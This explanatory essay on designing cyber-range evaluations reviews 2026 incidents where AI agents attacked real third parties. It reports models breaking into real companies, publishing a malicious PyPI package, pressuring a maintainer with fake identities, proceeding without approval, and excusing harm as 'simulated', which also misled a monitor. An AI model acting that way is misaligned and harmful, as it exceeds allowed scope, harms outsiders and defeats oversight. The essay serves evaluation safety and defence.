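Only the scope column determines whether the agent may attack. Scope can also depend on the action, as when an exercise lets the agent download software from a public registry but not publish any there.

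### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. The prompt did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

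Six in 141,006 is not a useful estimate of how often a model would do this, because few of those runs probably combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't crack. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, said that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

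The three models in the July disclosure read the signs of a real network differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real one. After failing to get the flag, it found the real company's website and attacked that, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the site was reachable and the name fitted.
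- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems did. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it decided that the internet was simulated. It even treated the date, 2026, as proof of staging.
- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It broke into a stranger's system, and stopped after recognising a real company.

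OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models made the same kind of mistake as Opus 4.7. In an Irregular test, it exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. One such mistake may also make another more likely. On the site it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. These names would make a real site look like part of a game to an agent that arrived later.

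### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic said that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It added that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. In September, Anthropic (2026) revised this account, saying that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what the models said, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

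In one test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of output from the incident by itself, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because the copies also lacked the model's briefing, which had falsely ruled out internet access. An agent that trusted that briefing would read the same output differently even if it had no bias.

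Better evidence comes from replays, in which Anthropic restarted each model from a point in its own transcript, changed what the model saw there and recorded what it did next.

| Model | After cues that the target was real | After cues about scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Engaged with the real site in 67% of replays, against 69% with no change | 23% after a notice on the site forbidding access, and 0% after a note from the operator |
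| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept to its plan about 45% of the time with or without realistic details, but dropped the original route whenever the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Stopped in 90% of replays if a reminder of scope was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | Stopped in 5.5% of replays after seeing the real company's name, and in all of them when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real | Recent reminders worked better than older ones |

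Opus 4.7 already accepted that the site was real, so further proof did not affect its behaviour, but it behaved very differently when it saw a sign that it lacked permission. An evaluator who asked it only whether the target was real would have predicted its behaviour badly. The 5.5% figure also weakens the suggestion made in July that newer models respond better, because the research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly due to chance.

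These replays start far into a transcript, so each model continues from a long series of its own earlier actions. Other language models simulated the replies in the longer replays and graded the results. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### AISI's 122 runs

In AISI's incident, the internet access was deliberate. The *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two ranges in late July. It reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs.

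| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 43 runs were not independent, so nine in 43 (21%) is not a reliable rate. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

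In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on the fourth day, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the code-hosting site, was probably "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have believed that two developers on the site were part of the exercise, though they had no connection to it, so it may have judged the site and its users differently. Written reasoning is weak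 evidence of either belief, as Anthropic's correction shows, so AISI is right to leave the question open.

AISI's explanation of the causes is firmer. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, nobody had told them not to use the internet against outsiders, and no monitor checked for this behavior during the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think no solution existed within the scope of the task. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the range as intended.

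According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the range's networks as in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but five other models made no similar attacks under the same conditions. However, those models averaged fewer than nine runs each and may have been less capable or less persistent.

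### Briefings that stay true

If a briefing wrongly says that there is no internet access, an agent can reason correctly from it to the false conclusion that any machine it can contact belongs to the simulation. If the agent then attacks a third party's machine, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent has poor judgement about scope or trusted the briefing.

Evaluators can't rule out every fault, so they should tell the agent in its briefing what to do if it finds one. For the example network, they could write: "We have tried to block internet access. If you find a way out, stop and report it." That wording is true even if the block fails. Anthropic accepts that telling Claude about its internet access might have changed what it did when it reached real systems.

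A briefing that is accurate at the start of a run can become false during it. The research model's task was possible until its target shut down, after which the model could reach the flag only by going outside the exercise. The evaluator should therefore keep checking that the target is still running and end the run if it isn't.

### An edge that the network enforces

A firewall can stop an agent from reaching a stranger's machine, whatever the agent believes. The designer has to test the firewall from every machine in the range. The research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test from its starting machine might have missed the problem. On the example network, W, F, X, J and D should each try to contact an outside address before every run, and every attempt should fail. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for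 a setting to change, so the designer also needs to repeat the test during the run.

Restricting the agent to a list of approved sites reduces the risk of leaked answers, but it protects outsiders only if the agent has read-only access to those sites. PyPI and GitHub are obvious sites to approve, but both accept uploads. Copying the necessary software onto a server inside the range avoids this problem, but the agent then lacks any tools that nobody thought to copy. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

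Isolation can fail too. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown weakness, so evaluators also need a live monitor that stops the run when traffic leaves the range.

Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript with and without the agent's reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. The agent had insisted in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and this persuaded the monitor too. A rule that stops the run at the first outside connection applies regardless of the reason given for that connection.

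### A scope that the agent can apply

Naming the target company is a poor way to define scope, because a real company may have the same name. Addresses are better, but listing the five addresses on the example network would reveal that J and D exist, which is an answer leak. The designer can instead put the exercise in one large block of addresses and declare the whole block in scope. Most of the addresses would be unused, so this scope would reveal nothing about the route. If the block comes from the ranges that internet standards reserve for private networks, no public website can have an address in it. The agent can then tell from a target's address whether it is in scope, without having to judge whether it looks real.

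The briefing also needs a rule for everything outside the block and limits on what the agent may do with any outside service it is allowed to use. AISI's prompt included the list of networks but not those limits.

Reminders quickly lost their effect on Mythos 5, so a rule that the agent read hours ago may have little influence. Repeating the scope with every result the agent receives would keep it recent, but would use extra tokens and make the run slightly less like a real attack.

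Agents also need a way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model with permission to end the task if the environment had failed, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, largely because the model kept trying to abort.

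Requiring the agent to ask before it leaves the block may not be enough. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in simulated tests GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval, so the network has to hold the action until a person answers.

### What realistic ranges teach an agent

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or program was fake. It was right that they were fake, so nothing in those episodes corrected the habit.

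Crude ranges could strengthen the habit by teaching agents that an odd certificate or an implausible date means that nothing matters. Real networks contain oddities too. But making ranges more convincing doesn't solve the problem, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of real after a sign = odds of real before × P(sign | real network) / P(sign | range)

More realistic ranges give an agent less evidence for telling a real network from a copy. Suppose 1 in 100 of the networks an agent encounters is real. Seeing a sign that is ten times as common on real networks as in ranges raises the probability that the network is real from 1% to about 9%. If designers make the sign equally common in ranges, seeing it leaves the probability at 1%.

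Even a small chance of attacking a stranger's system may be too high. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% at most and continued. An agent that checks whether the target's address is in scope doesn't need this estimate.

The designer can therefore keep the inside of the range convincing and make its edge obvious. A gateway could answer every attempt to leave with a notice that the exercise ends there. The notice reveals nothing about the route to D, but it does remind the agent that it is in an exercise, which matters if the evaluator wants to know how the agent would behave outside one.

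A designer can also test whether agents respect scope by putting a simulated outsider inside a sealed range, where overstepping hurts no one. Anthropic built such a scenario, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary range.

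### Does recognising a test change what agents do?

In that scenario, every run with a severely harmful action also contained reasoning that something was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only when they had described the environment as simulated. This belief may have led to the harmful actions, or a model trying to finish its task may have used it as an excuse.

The replays of the research model help to separate these explanations. Researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, and the model stopped in 14% of replays when the sentence was neutral, in none when it stated that the internet was simulated, and in all when it stated that the internet was real. The stated belief therefore affected what that model did. But an inserted sentence may work more like an instruction than like a conclusion the model reached itself. Mythos 5 hardly changed what it did when realistic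 details led it to say that its target might be real.

Being observed may also affect a model's answers, as distinct from what it attacks. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an agent knowing it is being tested. The prompts in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents presented the work to every agent as an exercise, and the replays varied only whether the target was real or permitted. The experiments also don't show whether recognising a test changes an agent's score inside the range. An agent might hold back to look less capable, or take risks, such as hundreds of failed logins, that it would avoid on a live network. AISI lists possible awareness of evaluation as an important limitation of its sabotage tests, which are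 separate from its cyber ranges.

An evaluator could test this directly on a sealed range. Every agent would get the same objective and list of permitted addresses. Half of the briefings would call the work an exercise, and the other half would not say whether it was one, so no agent would be told anything false. The evaluator would compare how often each group reached D and how often each attacked the simulated outsider. Some agents in the second group would work out that they were in a range anyway, so the evaluator would also have to question copies of agents in that group during the run, and treat their answers with the caution Anthropic learned to apply to Mythos 5's.
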